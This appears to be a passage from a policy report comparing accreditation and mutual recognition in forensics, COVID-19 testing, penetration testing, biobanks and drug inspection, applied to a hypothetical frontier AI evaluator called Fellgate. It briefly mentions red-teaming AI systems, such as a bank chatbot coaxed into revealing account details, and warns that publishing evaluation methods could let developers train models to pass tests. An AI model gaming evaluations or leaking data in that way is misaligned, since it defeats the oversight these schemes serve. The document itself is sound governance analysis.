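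Accreditation in this field does not always depend on exact tool versions. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for one commercial laboratory lists an in-house method for examining phones with the commercial tools UFED 4PC, Inseyets or XRY, without version numbers. The laboratory can therefore install an update without asking UKAS to rewrite that entry, but it still has to decide how much to validate. The schedule had reached its 25th issue by July 2026, so even a scope without version numbers may need frequent revision.

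The Regulator also lets experts use new or rarely needed methods outside their accredited scope. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Declarations of compliance and non-compliance with the code of practice* requires the expert to state in the report that the method is outside the scope and to attach an explanation of how the unit controlled the risks. An AI evaluator could report results in the same way from a scaffold it had finished the week before. An AI regulator would then get the result from the better scaffold, with a warning that no assessor had examined it.

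The rules are still changing. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities statutory code of practice version 2*, in force since 2 October 2025, requires every forensic unit to run a quality management system and, for specified activities, to hold accreditation. It also gives the Regulator more control over accreditation. According to the Forensic Science Regulator's *Annual Report 25 July 2024* (2026), the Regulator now determines which ISO standards apply, how to interpret them and what a scope must cover, and has begun talks with UKAS about changing the accreditation process. The report still lists digital forensics as an area of low compliance, nearly nine years after the 2017 deadline.

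The Forensic Science Regulator's *Digital Forensics Specialist Group Minutes 2 February 2026* (2026) record that the new Regulator told the group the field was moving quickly and that he might issue another version of the code in 2027. One member complained that units sometimes spend more effort on validation than the risk justifies. The group made accreditation its first priority, including how detailed accreditation scopes should be and whether UKAS's assessors are consistent.

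One remedy is central validation, in which one organisation tests a method and others adopt the results. The code now allows for this, but the Forensic Science Regulator's office warned that units adopting a method may not understand its limitations. They would also have to check that it works with their own staff and equipment. AI evaluators could share validation of a scaffold in the same way, but each would still need to show that it could run the scaffold properly.

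For crime scenes, the Forensic Science Regulator has gone further and suspended an accreditation requirement that was not working well. The earlier rules had led to separate inspections of 149 police sites, even where several belonged to one force and followed the same procedures. The Regulator planned to reinstate accreditation in April 2027, but its *Regulator's Notification* (2026) changed the requirement again. According to UKAS's *Technical Bulletin* (2026), forces now have to meet a series of milestones, the first of which covers minimum technical scope and competence and is due by 6 April 2027.

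Digital forensics is probably the closest of these fields to frontier AI evaluation. Both use software that can fail when another company makes a change, and ISO/IEC 17025 can apply to both. The main difference is that a forensic unit can put known messages on a test phone and check whether its tool finds them all. An evaluator can plant a known ability in a model, but has no complete list of what a new frontier model can do.

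### COVID-19 testing and the Immensa laboratory

In 2020 Britain needed far more COVID-19 tests than its public laboratories could process. Medical laboratories had usually taken six to 12 months to become accredited, and UKAS had stopped visiting sites for the first six months of the pandemic. The government and UKAS therefore created a faster route for private providers, who sold tests mainly to travellers and employers. It had three stages:

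1. Under *2020 No. 1549* (2020), the regulations for the scheme, a provider had to apply to UKAS and declare that it met the government's minimum standards. It could then start testing.
2. Within four weeks, it had to undergo an appraisal by UKAS. This covered 13 key requirements, according to Lab News' *COVID-19*, in areas such as clinical expertise, equipment and validation.
3. UKAS then assessed it fully. *How to become a private provider of COVID-19 testing*, the government's guidance, gave it four months after the second stage to get a positive recommendation and six months to become accredited.

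A private COVID-19 testing provider that missed a deadline had to stop testing. The government extended the deadlines for early applicants to 30 June 2021 for a recommendation and 31 August for accreditation, according to UKAS's *Deadline for Private Providers of COVID-19 Testing and Sampling*. UKAS promised to review each provider's first evidence of corrections within two weeks.

The scheme grew quickly. UKAS's *Statement on accreditation status of Immensa Health Clinic Ltd*, which followed the failure in October 2021, reported that UKAS had received more than 500 applications for COVID-19 work and accredited 245 public and private organisations. UKAS's *Delivering public confidence in private providers of Covid-19 testing* later put the number of accredited private providers at more than 500. The government ended provisional approval on 1 January 2024, after which providers needed accreditation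 before they could trade.

These numbers show that an accreditation body can work much faster when the government sets deadlines and the applicants do similar work, but they do not measure how accurate the provisional laboratories were. UKAS also had an existing standard for medical laboratories and assessors who knew it well, and frontier evaluation has neither.

The best-known failure in British COVID-19 testing happened outside this scheme. Between 2 September and 12 October 2021, Immensa's laboratory in Wolverhampton told tens of thousands of infected people that they did not have the virus. The laboratory had a contract with NHS Test and Trace, the government's testing service, which had its own approval process.

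UKAS never accredited Immensa. UKHSA's *Final report of the Serious Untoward Incident investigation*, by the public health agency that absorbed NHS Test and Trace, sets out what happened to its application:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2020 | Immensa applied through the private route for a test made by PerkinElmer |
| 26 July 2021 | It told UKAS that it wanted to use a test made by Nonacus |
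| 17 August | It said that it no longer used the PerkinElmer test for private work, which left only the Nonacus test in the application |
| 2 September | It began testing for the government again, using the PerkinElmer test |
| 17 September | UKAS's assessors recommended accreditation for the Nonacus test, subject to conditions |
| 12 October | UKHSA suspended testing at the laboratory |
| 26 October | UKAS withdrew the recommendation because testing had stopped at the site |

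The errors occurred on the PerkinElmer test, which UKAS's assessors had no reason to examine. It was giving false negatives while they were recommending a different test in the same laboratory for accreditation. Even that test was not accredited, because Immensa still had to supply evidence and someone else at UKAS would have made the final decision. CQI's *The vital role of UKAS accreditation in Covid-19 testing* reports that officials nevertheless said the laboratory had accreditation to all the appropriate standards.

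Immensa's government contracts required accreditation, but officials did not enforce this requirement. For the second contract, they accepted a statement that Immensa was willing to seek accreditation. Before testing began, they also checked the laboratory's documents against 34 criteria, without visiting it. UKHSA found that officials had let the laboratory complete an earlier contract before they finished this check. They finished it on 26 August 2021, a week before the false results began.

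The immediate cause was that Immensa's staff had set the wrong threshold for how much virus counted as a positive result. The laboratory had submitted a validation report in which its PerkinElmer results agreed perfectly with those of two other tests. The investigators could not tell whether the validation had been too weak to detect the error or staff had changed the threshold afterwards.

Hounsome, Herr and colleagues (2024), in *Epidemiological impact of a large number of false negative SARS-CoV-2 test results*, estimated that about 39,000 false negatives led to about 55,000 extra infections. ITV News' *Investigators estimate 20 deaths and 55,000 infections linked to blunder* (2022) reported official estimates of about 680 extra hospital admissions and just over 20 deaths in the worst affected areas. All these figures depend on modelling what would have happened if the results had been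 correct.

UKHSA found failings in several of NHS Test and Trace's management systems, but concluded that correcting any single one would not necessarily have prevented the error. The investigators did not find that accreditation would have prevented it either. They found that officials could have identified the problem sooner. Local staff named the laboratory as a possible cause on 22 and 30 September, after the share of positive results from one test site fell, but nobody appears to have followed this up.

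The investigators recommended that UKHSA require accreditation by default. If an emergency made that impossible, UKHSA should publish a staged route to accreditation, agreed with UKAS and with a time limit. UKHSA had already begun requiring new laboratories to be accredited before they started work. It also began monitoring laboratories' results daily (UKHSA, 2022).

Daily monitoring is the hardest lesson to apply to AI. A COVID-19 laboratory processes thousands of samples, so an unusual fall in positive results can reveal an error within days. People can also compare its results with those of home tests. An AI evaluator may test only a dozen models a year, too few for one wrong score to stand out. An authority could get a little of the same protection by having a second evaluator repeat a sample of the tests.

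### Penetration testing and CREST

Penetration testers attack a customer's computer systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. New vulnerabilities appear constantly, so an approved list of attacks would soon be out of date. CREST, a non-profit founded in 2006, instead accredits firms on how they work and separately certifies individual testers by examination. Some of the exams require testers to break into practice systems. The tester chooses the attacks for each job, and the customer relies on the tester's skill and the firm's supervision.

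CREST is an industry body whose members include the firms it accredits, so it is less independent of them than UKAS is of the laboratories it assesses. It has an interest in high standards, because a poor firm could damage the reputation of the others, but it also has an interest in keeping its members.

AI has tested this approach. By the time CREST opened its first AI accreditation on 28 July 2026, 69% of penetration-testing providers already used AI, according to CREST research cited by Simpson (2026). Firms could adopt it without waiting for CREST to approve each tool. But their customers had no specific assurance about how firms used it, such as whether a person checked the AI's findings or where customer data went.

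CREST's July accreditation has two parts. New general requirements cover how a firm governs its use of AI and what it tells customers, and an annex to the penetration-testing standard covers the use of AI in the tests. More than 50 members had begun the process by launch. CREST added these requirements to its existing standards instead of creating a new system, which probably saved time.

CREST followed this in August with a separate accreditation for firms that test other organisations' AI systems. Tarre (2026), in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*, reports that assessors will consider the competence of a firm's testers, its methods and tools, how it identifies AI-specific risks, and the evidence for its conclusions. A firm must already hold CREST's penetration-testing accreditation or apply for both together. The standard covers the whole system around a model, including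 its instructions, memory, data sources and tools.

Such a firm might find that a bank's chatbot reveals account details when a customer phrases a question cleverly. Fellgate asks whether a model could break into the bank. Both jobs need people who understand hacking and language models, but a firm could be excellent at the first without knowing how to draw out a frontier model's full capabilities. CREST's criteria would still be a useful starting point for Fellgate's assessors, because the criteria concern how a firm reaches its findings and do not depend on a particular set of tasks.

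The accreditations are only months old, so it is too early to judge their results. The share of firms that apply would not show whether those firms test well. As in frontier evaluation, a customer whose tester finds no problems cannot easily tell whether the tester missed any.

### What kept pace

These are selected cases, not a controlled comparison. Failures are also better documented than successes, because they lead to inquiries and evidence to Parliament. Even so, the clearest difference between the cases is what each approval covered.

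| What the approval covered | What happened when something changed |
|---|---|
| An exact version of a cryptographic module | The vendor needed a new decision, and some modules waited about a year |
| One manufacturer's COVID-19 test at one site | The application no longer covered the test that Immensa used for the government |
| A forensic method that uses named tools | The unit could update its tools, but many had no sound way to decide what to validate again |
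| A penetration-testing firm and its people | Firms could adopt AI at once, but CREST took years to set requirements for its use |

Only approval of people and procedures let testers change their methods immediately. But CREST's approval stayed current partly because CREST asked testers little about changes when they made them. An accreditation body that gave AI evaluators the same freedom would need to examine their new methods soon afterwards, much as UKAS does with a flexible scope.

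Provisional approval had mixed results. It allowed COVID-19 laboratories to work while UKAS assessed them, but they had to complete the assessment by a set date or stop work. It did little to shorten the process for cryptographic modules because the programme still had too few reviewers. Provisional approval of AI evaluators would have the same weakness if the accreditation body could not find enough technical assessors before the deadline. Officials would then have to extend the deadline or stop competent evaluators from working.

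Lighter rules for small changes probably did more to reduce the cryptographic queue, and they would suit many of the changes an evaluator makes. But it is hard to decide which changes count as small. At Immensa, a single threshold setting on a COVID-19 machine turned about 39,000 positive results into negative ones. Raising a token limit is a similarly minor edit to an evaluator's code, but it greatly improved models' performance in UK AISI's network tests.

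An accreditation body should therefore classify changes by their effect on results. Fellgate could rerun the same open-weight model on a fixed set of tasks after every change to its scaffold or settings, however trivial. If the score moved by more than an agreed amount, Fellgate would have to fully validate the method before using it in an accredited report. This would not catch a setting that affects only newer models, so Fellgate would also have to replace the reference model from time to time.

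## Whether accredited competence is out of date before it is recognised abroad

Even if UKAS keeps up with every change that the fictional evaluator Fellgate makes to its methods, a Canadian regulator still has to decide whether to accept Fellgate's reports. By the time it does, Fellgate may have replaced the methods that UKAS's assessors examined. The recognition lag is the time between an evaluator becoming competent and a foreign authority accepting its results. It has lasted years in other new fields, but AI testing could probably skip several of the steps that caused the delay.

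### From a standard to a foreign regulator

A new kind of accredited work usually goes through five stages. The table gives dates for two recent examples, biobanks (which store biological samples for research) and bodies that certify AI management systems.

| Stage | Who controls it | Biobanks | Certifiers of AI management systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ISO and its national members | 2018 | December 2023 |
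| National programme | The accreditation body | Running in Australia by 2022 | In development in Britain in July 2024; open in Singapore from February 2025 |
| First accreditations | The accreditation body and its first applicants | Australia 2022; Britain October 2024 | Britain November 2025 |
| Coverage by a recognition arrangement | The arrangement's members, who vote, and then peer evaluators | Applications open from June 2022; Australia recognised July 2023; Europe still waiting in February 2026 | In the Asia-Pacific arrangement by September 2025 |
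| Acceptance abroad | The foreign regulator or legislature | Varies by country | Varies by country |

Some of these stages can overlap, but an accreditation body cannot get recognition in advance, because the peer-evaluation rules of IAF/ILAC (2025) require it to have carried out at least one accreditation procedure in each scope of the arrangement for which it applies. When a field needs its own place in the arrangement, the first organisations to become accredited must therefore wait for their accreditation to be recognised abroad.

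Adding a field to the arrangement also takes time. For a public standard, the IAF (2025) procedure begins with a member's proposal, which two committees must approve. A task force then analyses the standard, and the whole membership votes. Accreditation bodies can apply only after IAF has prepared any extra guidance and made any changes needed for peer evaluation. The procedure sets no deadlines for these steps.

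### Biobanks

Biobanking shows that procedure can cause much of the lag. ISO published its standard for biobanks, ISO 20387, in 2018. ILAC's members voted to add biobanking to their arrangement but could not accept applications until they had revised the arrangement's rules, according to ILAC's *Latest revisions of P4, P5 and R6 published*. The new rules came out in June 2022, about four years after the standard.

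Australia then moved quickly. NATA accredited its first biobank, at Monash University, in 2022, according to LabOnline's *NATA internationally recognised for its biobanking accreditation* (2023). Peer evaluators visited NATA in March 2023, and by late July it had become the second accreditation body in the world to be recognised for biobanking (NATA, 2023). The Monash biobank had waited between seven and 19 months for that recognition, depending on when in 2022 it was accredited. NATA was fortunate that its regular four-yearly evaluation was due, because it could add biobanking to that visit.

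In Britain, UKAS accredited its first biobank in October 2024, a month before UKAS's own peer evaluation, but the European arrangement did not yet cover biobanking. EA had trained evaluators and a working system in place from 2023. It then waited until May 2025 for confirmation that the European version of ISO 20387 counted as a harmonised standard, according to EA (2026). UKAS could not apply until then, and it was still seeking recognition in mid-2025 (UKAS, 2025).

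EA will launch the biobanking arrangement once two accreditation bodies have passed peer evaluation. When EA (2026) reported on progress in late February 2026 or soon after, one had passed and seven more evaluations were planned for the year. By then, the British biobank had waited at least 16 months. Even after the launch, recognition outside Europe will depend on a separate evaluation of EA, which was due to begin by July 2026.

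That two-step route has caused delay before. In May 2019, UKAS gained European recognition for accrediting producers of reference materials, but according to its *New addition to our ILAC MRA scope*, it had no wider recognition until ILAC had evaluated EA. All the European signatories then gained this wider recognition together. Under the current rules, if a regional group has no recognition for a field, its members can instead apply to another region or directly to the global organisation.

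These delays came from waiting for votes, legal confirmation and the next slot in an evaluation calendar, and had little to do with the quality of the biobanks. For biobanks, the delays probably did only modest harm, since a freezer that keeps tissue properly one year is likely to do so the next.

### AI management systems

Accreditation for AI management systems has moved faster, at least in some places. UKAS was developing its programme in July 2024, according to the trade association BMTA, seven months after ISO published ISO/IEC 42001. The Singapore Accreditation Council opened its programme on 17 February 2025 (*Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*, 2025). In September 2025, UKAS had seven certifiers near the end of its pilot and another 12 in progress. Its assessors were observing certifiers at work in Britain, the United States,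 China and India (UKAS).

BSI (2025) announced on 17 November that it was the first certifier to get UKAS accreditation, 23 months after the standard appeared. UKAS has since ended the pilot and moved the work to its ordinary operations team. Part of the wait may have been for ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the certifiers themselves and was not published until 2025.

The regional accreditation group for Asia and the Pacific had already added both standards to its arrangement by 20 September 2025 (APAC, 2025). By comparison, ISO published its anti-bribery standard in 2016, but IAF members did not vote to include it in the global arrangement until December 2024. European signatories gained global recognition for it on 1 August 2025, about nine years after publication. The arrangement's members can evidently add standards much faster when they want to.

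Yet BSI, which already had an accreditation from the Dutch accreditation body, added an American one from ANAB in March 2026. BSI (2026) presents the American accreditation as a way to give confidence to the US market. Marketing may have been a reason, since BSI could announce that it was first in three countries. But customers who fully trusted the arrangement would have had little reason to care which accreditation body had done the assessment. An evaluator with 20 staff probably could not afford three sets of assessors, as a large certifier can.

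### The EU–US agreement on drug factories

The European Union and the United States needed far longer to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories. They signed an agreement in 1998 but never fully implemented the part on medicines. That part began to work on 1 November 2017, 19 years later, according to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026).

Even then, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognised the inspectorates of only eight European countries. EMA's *EU-US mutual recognition of inspections of medicines manufacturers enters operational phase* notes that the FDA had never before recognised a foreign inspectorate. The FDA added the last of the 28 countries, Slovakia, in July 2019. The two sides began recognising each other's inspections of veterinary medicines in May 2023, and the FDA finished assessing the European authorities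 for these medicines on 29 May 2026. The agreement still does not cover vaccines for people.

The technical work took less than the full 19 years. Abram and Abdoo explain in *FDA Statement on Ensuring Patient Safety, Manufacturing Quality through EU Partnership* that a 2012 American law revived the idea by letting the FDA recognise inspections by capable foreign authorities. The FDA and the EU then worked closely together for about five years. FDA staff observed European audits of each inspectorate against 78 indicators, and watched each inspectorate inspect a factory. The work was slow partly because every country organised its inspectorate differently.

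The effort did save work, because before the agreement took effect, American and European inspectors sometimes visited the same factory in the same year, even if it had a good record. But the governments had to examine 28 public authorities, and a regulator deciding whether to accept reports from one AI evaluator would have much less to check. The case is therefore better evidence about the final stage of recognition than about the whole process. It shows that a signed agreement can have almost no practical effect until officials have both the legal authority and the confidence to use it.

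### How much of the wait applies to AI testing

An AI evaluator that applied as a testing laboratory would avoid most of what delayed the biobanks. The arrangement already covers testing under ISO/IEC 17025 as a single broad field. APAC's list has more than 20 additional standards and schemes for different kinds of management-system certification, but only one for testing, the World Anti-Doping Agency's rules for laboratories that test athletes. Otherwise, each laboratory's accreditation scope specifies what it tests.

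ILAC (2022) limits mutual recognition to fields for which both accreditation bodies have signed the arrangement. IAF (2026) confirms that the new global arrangement covers the fields of the two arrangements it replaced. If UKAS accredited Fellgate under ISO/IEC 17025 in December 2026, the new arrangement would therefore cover Fellgate at once, without ISO first having to write a standard for frontier evaluations, the members having to vote, or UKAS needing another peer evaluation.

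Later changes of method should be quick too. Fellgate could add a new scaffold under a flexible scope without waiting for the arrangement, which has no separate approval for scaffolds. An evaluator would face most of the start-up delay only once, while UKAS built a programme and found assessors. Even the British biobank's 16 months would be only about 13% of a ten-year period, but the delay would still matter if the most dangerous models arrived during it.

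Immediate coverage would, however, give a foreign regulator no information specific to AI. A team of 11 experts examined UKAS in November 2024 and found it competent to accredit testing laboratories. They could not have judged how UKAS would later assess an evaluator of frontier models, so the Canadian regulator would be relying on a general judgment that predated the work it cared about.

The arrangement's members could give frontier evaluation its own rules, as they have for anti-doping. That would make recognition more informative but bring back some of the delay. When IAF added privately owned certification schemes, the steps with deadlines alone added up to about 200 days before the final vote. Accreditation bodies would then need peer evaluation for the new rules. It might be better to start with general recognition and add specific rules later, so that evaluators would not have to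 wait.

### What peer evaluators would see

Peer evaluation happens only about every four years. Peers evaluated UKAS in November 2024, so the next evaluation should be due around November 2028. If UKAS accredited Fellgate in December 2026, nearly two years would pass before peers evaluated UKAS again.

Even then, peer evaluators might not look at its AI work, because they watch only a sample of an accreditation body's assessments. Under the rules published in September 2025, they should normally watch at least one assessment for each accreditation standard. If the risk seems low, they can skip some standards, as long as they cover at least half in each evaluation and all of them over two. Watching an assessment of a concrete-testing laboratory would count for ISO/IEC 17025, so peers could meet the requirement without ever seeing an AI evaluator assessed. They also review a sample of files,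 but it might not include Fellgate's.

Technical experts who are not qualified peer evaluators may serve on a team only for fields that have recently joined the arrangement. Testing joined long ago, so a specialist in frontier models would apparently have to qualify as a peer evaluator before taking part.

Peer evaluators can still choose to look at AI. They are supposed to plan according to risk, and they can ask to watch extra assessments. The members could agree that whenever an accreditation body has accredited an evaluator of frontier models, the peer team will watch it assess one such evaluator and check that its assessors know the field. This would require a decision about priorities more than a change in the rules, although the restriction on outside experts would have to be removed.

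Foreign regulators would still learn little from the evaluation, because the reports are confidential. Once the members had decided, UKAS could ask for permission to show a report to the Canadian regulator, giving a reason. A regulator wanting to know whether UKAS's AI assessors were competent should probably make it a condition of acceptance that UKAS make this request.

### When a regulator refuses anyway

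The arrangement cannot make a regulator accept accredited results, because under ILAC's terms it has no binding effect in domestic or international law and provides no recognition under any country's regulations. Its members promise to accept one another's results for their own purposes and to encourage others to do so. According to the German accreditation body, mutual recognition under the new global organisation can likewise follow only from a reference to the arrangement in law or in a contract (DAkkS (2026)). Germany had not joined the organisation by late April 2026, because its government was waiting for changes to the statutes.

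American electronics rules show how fast a regulator's policy can change. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires manufacturers to have most electronic devices tested before selling them in the United States. Until 2015 it accepted only laboratories in the United States or in countries with a mutual recognition agreement. It then began accepting laboratories elsewhere, judging them on technical ability regardless of who owned them, according to RCR Wireless News' *FCC bans 'bad labs' from certifying devices*.

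In May 2025 the FCC barred laboratories that foreign adversaries own or control. By the following April it had denied or withdrawn recognition for 23 laboratories, and it proposed returning to a reciprocity requirement (FCC (2026)). On 29 October 2026 it voted that from 1 December 2028 it would stop recognising laboratories and accreditation bodies in China and other countries without reciprocal agreements. The Express Tribune's *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026), a Reuters report, puts the share of electronics tested in China in 2025 at 82%. China's commerce ministry replied that it had repeatedly proposed talks on mutual recognition and that the US had responded negatively (Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to revoke FCC restrictions on China-based testing, certification bodies* (2026)).

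A laboratory in one of these countries could therefore be excellent and still lose its recognition. But the FCC also had evidence that recognition had not prevented bad work. In June, the FCC's *In Latest ‘Bad Labs’ Move, Chairman Carr Announces Enforcement Action* (2026) described a laboratory in Dongguan that had admitted submitting test reports with data copied from other reports. Identical reports had supported applications for 33 device registrations, often for completely different products.

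Frontier AI is at least as sensitive as consumer electronics. A government that distrusts a foreign laboratory's measurement of a radio signal seems unlikely to accept that laboratory's conclusion that a rival country's model cannot attack power stations. Recognition may work much better among allies, but speeding up accreditation would do little between rivals, because the regulator's objection would not be about competence.

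### How many methods survive the wait

If an evaluator replaces half its methods every *h* months, as in the earlier model of how assessments go out of date, the share of examined methods still in use after a lag of *L* months is 2^(−*L*/*h*). The last column of this table applies the same formula to slower-changing practices, such as record-keeping and experimental design, with *h* set to five years.

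| Time from assessment to foreign acceptance | Methods, *h* = 3 months | Methods, *h* = 6 months | Methods, *h* = 12 months | Procedures, *h* = 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 71% | 84% | 97% |
| 12 months | 6% | 25% | 50% | 87% |
| 16 months (the British biobank, at least) | 2% | 16% | 40% | 83% |
| 24 months | Under 1% | 6% | 25% | 76% |
| 5 years | Under 1% | Under 1% | 3% | 50% |

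If *h* is six months, a lag like the British biobank's would leave about one method in six still current. If the Canadian regulator thought it was recognising those methods, its recognition would be nearly useless on the day it began. If Fellgate's approval had a 12-month term like Singapore's, it would have expired before Canada accepted it.

Whether accredited competence is out of date before it is recognised abroad depends on what the regulator agrees to recognise. Suppose Fellgate uses 40 methods, replaces half of them every six months and waits 12 months for Canada's decision.

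- Canada might recognise only the methods that UKAS examined. Ten would still be in use when recognition began, and only five after another six months.
- Canada might also review every new method itself and take six months each time. At any moment, the methods old enough to have passed would be 2^(−6/6), or half, of those in use. Twenty of Fellgate's 40 methods would lack recognition, and this would still be true ten years later.
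- Canada might recognise any method that Fellgate had approved under its flexible scope. All 40 would then count from the first day.

A short delay for every new method can therefore do more harm than a long delay at the start. Even if Canada needed only three months per method, about 29% of Fellgate's methods would lack recognition at any time, and they would be the newest ones, which matter most for a new model. An evaluator negotiating with a foreign regulator should probably accept a slower first decision if that avoids separate approvals later.

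However, recognising procedures means trusting Fellgate's choice of new methods. The 87% in the table is reassuring only if the procedures that last are the ones that make Fellgate good at its work. If its best engineers left during the 12-month wait, Fellgate could lose most of its competence without any change to its written procedures. The regulator would therefore need to know about staff changes as well as methods.

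### Ways to shorten the lag

Provisional recognition would let a regulator accept some results while it was still checking the rest. The FDA did something similar by accepting European countries one at a time and leaving out work it was not ready to trust. It recognises Malta's inspections of human medicines, but not of sterile drugs (FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*). Slovakia's recognition covers only a narrow class of ingredients for oral drugs. A Canadian regulator could likewise accept Fellgate's network trials immediately and wait to accept tests that involve fine-tuning until a specialist had seen Fellgate do them.

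Provisional recognition should have an end date, or the regulator might never finish its checks. It would also be safer, at first, to rely on it only for reports that a model is dangerous. Such a report could justify further investigation, whereas a report that a model is safe might need a second opinion.

In a joint assessment, a Canadian specialist would join UKAS's team at Fellgate and see the same evidence. Canada could then decide within weeks instead of repeating the work, and Fellgate would avoid the separate assessments that BSI went through. Joint assessments would also make better use of the few people who understand frontier evaluations. The main difficulty might be security, since some tests of weapons-related capabilities involve information that governments are reluctant to show foreigners. The FDA's experience suggests that watching another country's inspectors builds confidence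 but takes time, although there are far fewer AI evaluators to assess than drug factories to inspect.

An evaluator could also go directly to an accreditation body that the foreign regulator already trusts. This already happens in new fields. For example, UKAS accredited a biobank at the Luxembourg Institute of Health in March 2026 (UKAS (2026)). This route would help an evaluator whose own country had no programme, but if every evaluator used the same one or two bodies, those bodies' few AI assessors could soon have a backlog.

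Suspensions also take time to be recognised abroad. If UKAS suspends Fellgate, Canada may keep relying on its reports until somebody notices. UKAS gives the dates of suspensions in its public list of sanctions, but refers readers to the suspended organisation for details of those it has imposed. A Canadian official would therefore have to ask Fellgate why it was suspended.

A shared live register would be more useful. It could show each evaluator's current scope, its methods with their dates, any suspension and the reason for it, and any withdrawn findings. Accreditation bodies would have to agree on a format and keep their entries current. They would also have to limit access to some details, because a public list of methods could help developers train models to pass the tests.

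Automatic notice of suspension would be the easiest remedy to introduce, because a similar rule already applies to accreditation bodies themselves. When the members of the arrangement suspend an accreditation body, they must notify all the other signatories, and they can require the suspended body to tell its laboratories and the people who rely on them. Accreditation bodies could likewise send notice of an AI evaluator's suspension within a day to every authority that had registered an interest.

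A notice can't be sent until someone discovers the fault, and that may be a foreign regulator. If Canada's regulator retested a model and got a much higher score than Fellgate had reported, UKAS would need to hear about it quickly. Members of the arrangement already have to investigate complaints from one another about laboratories they have accredited. That duty does not cover complaints from regulators, so the Canadian regulator would have to complain through Canada's accreditation body unless UKAS agreed to take the complaint directly.
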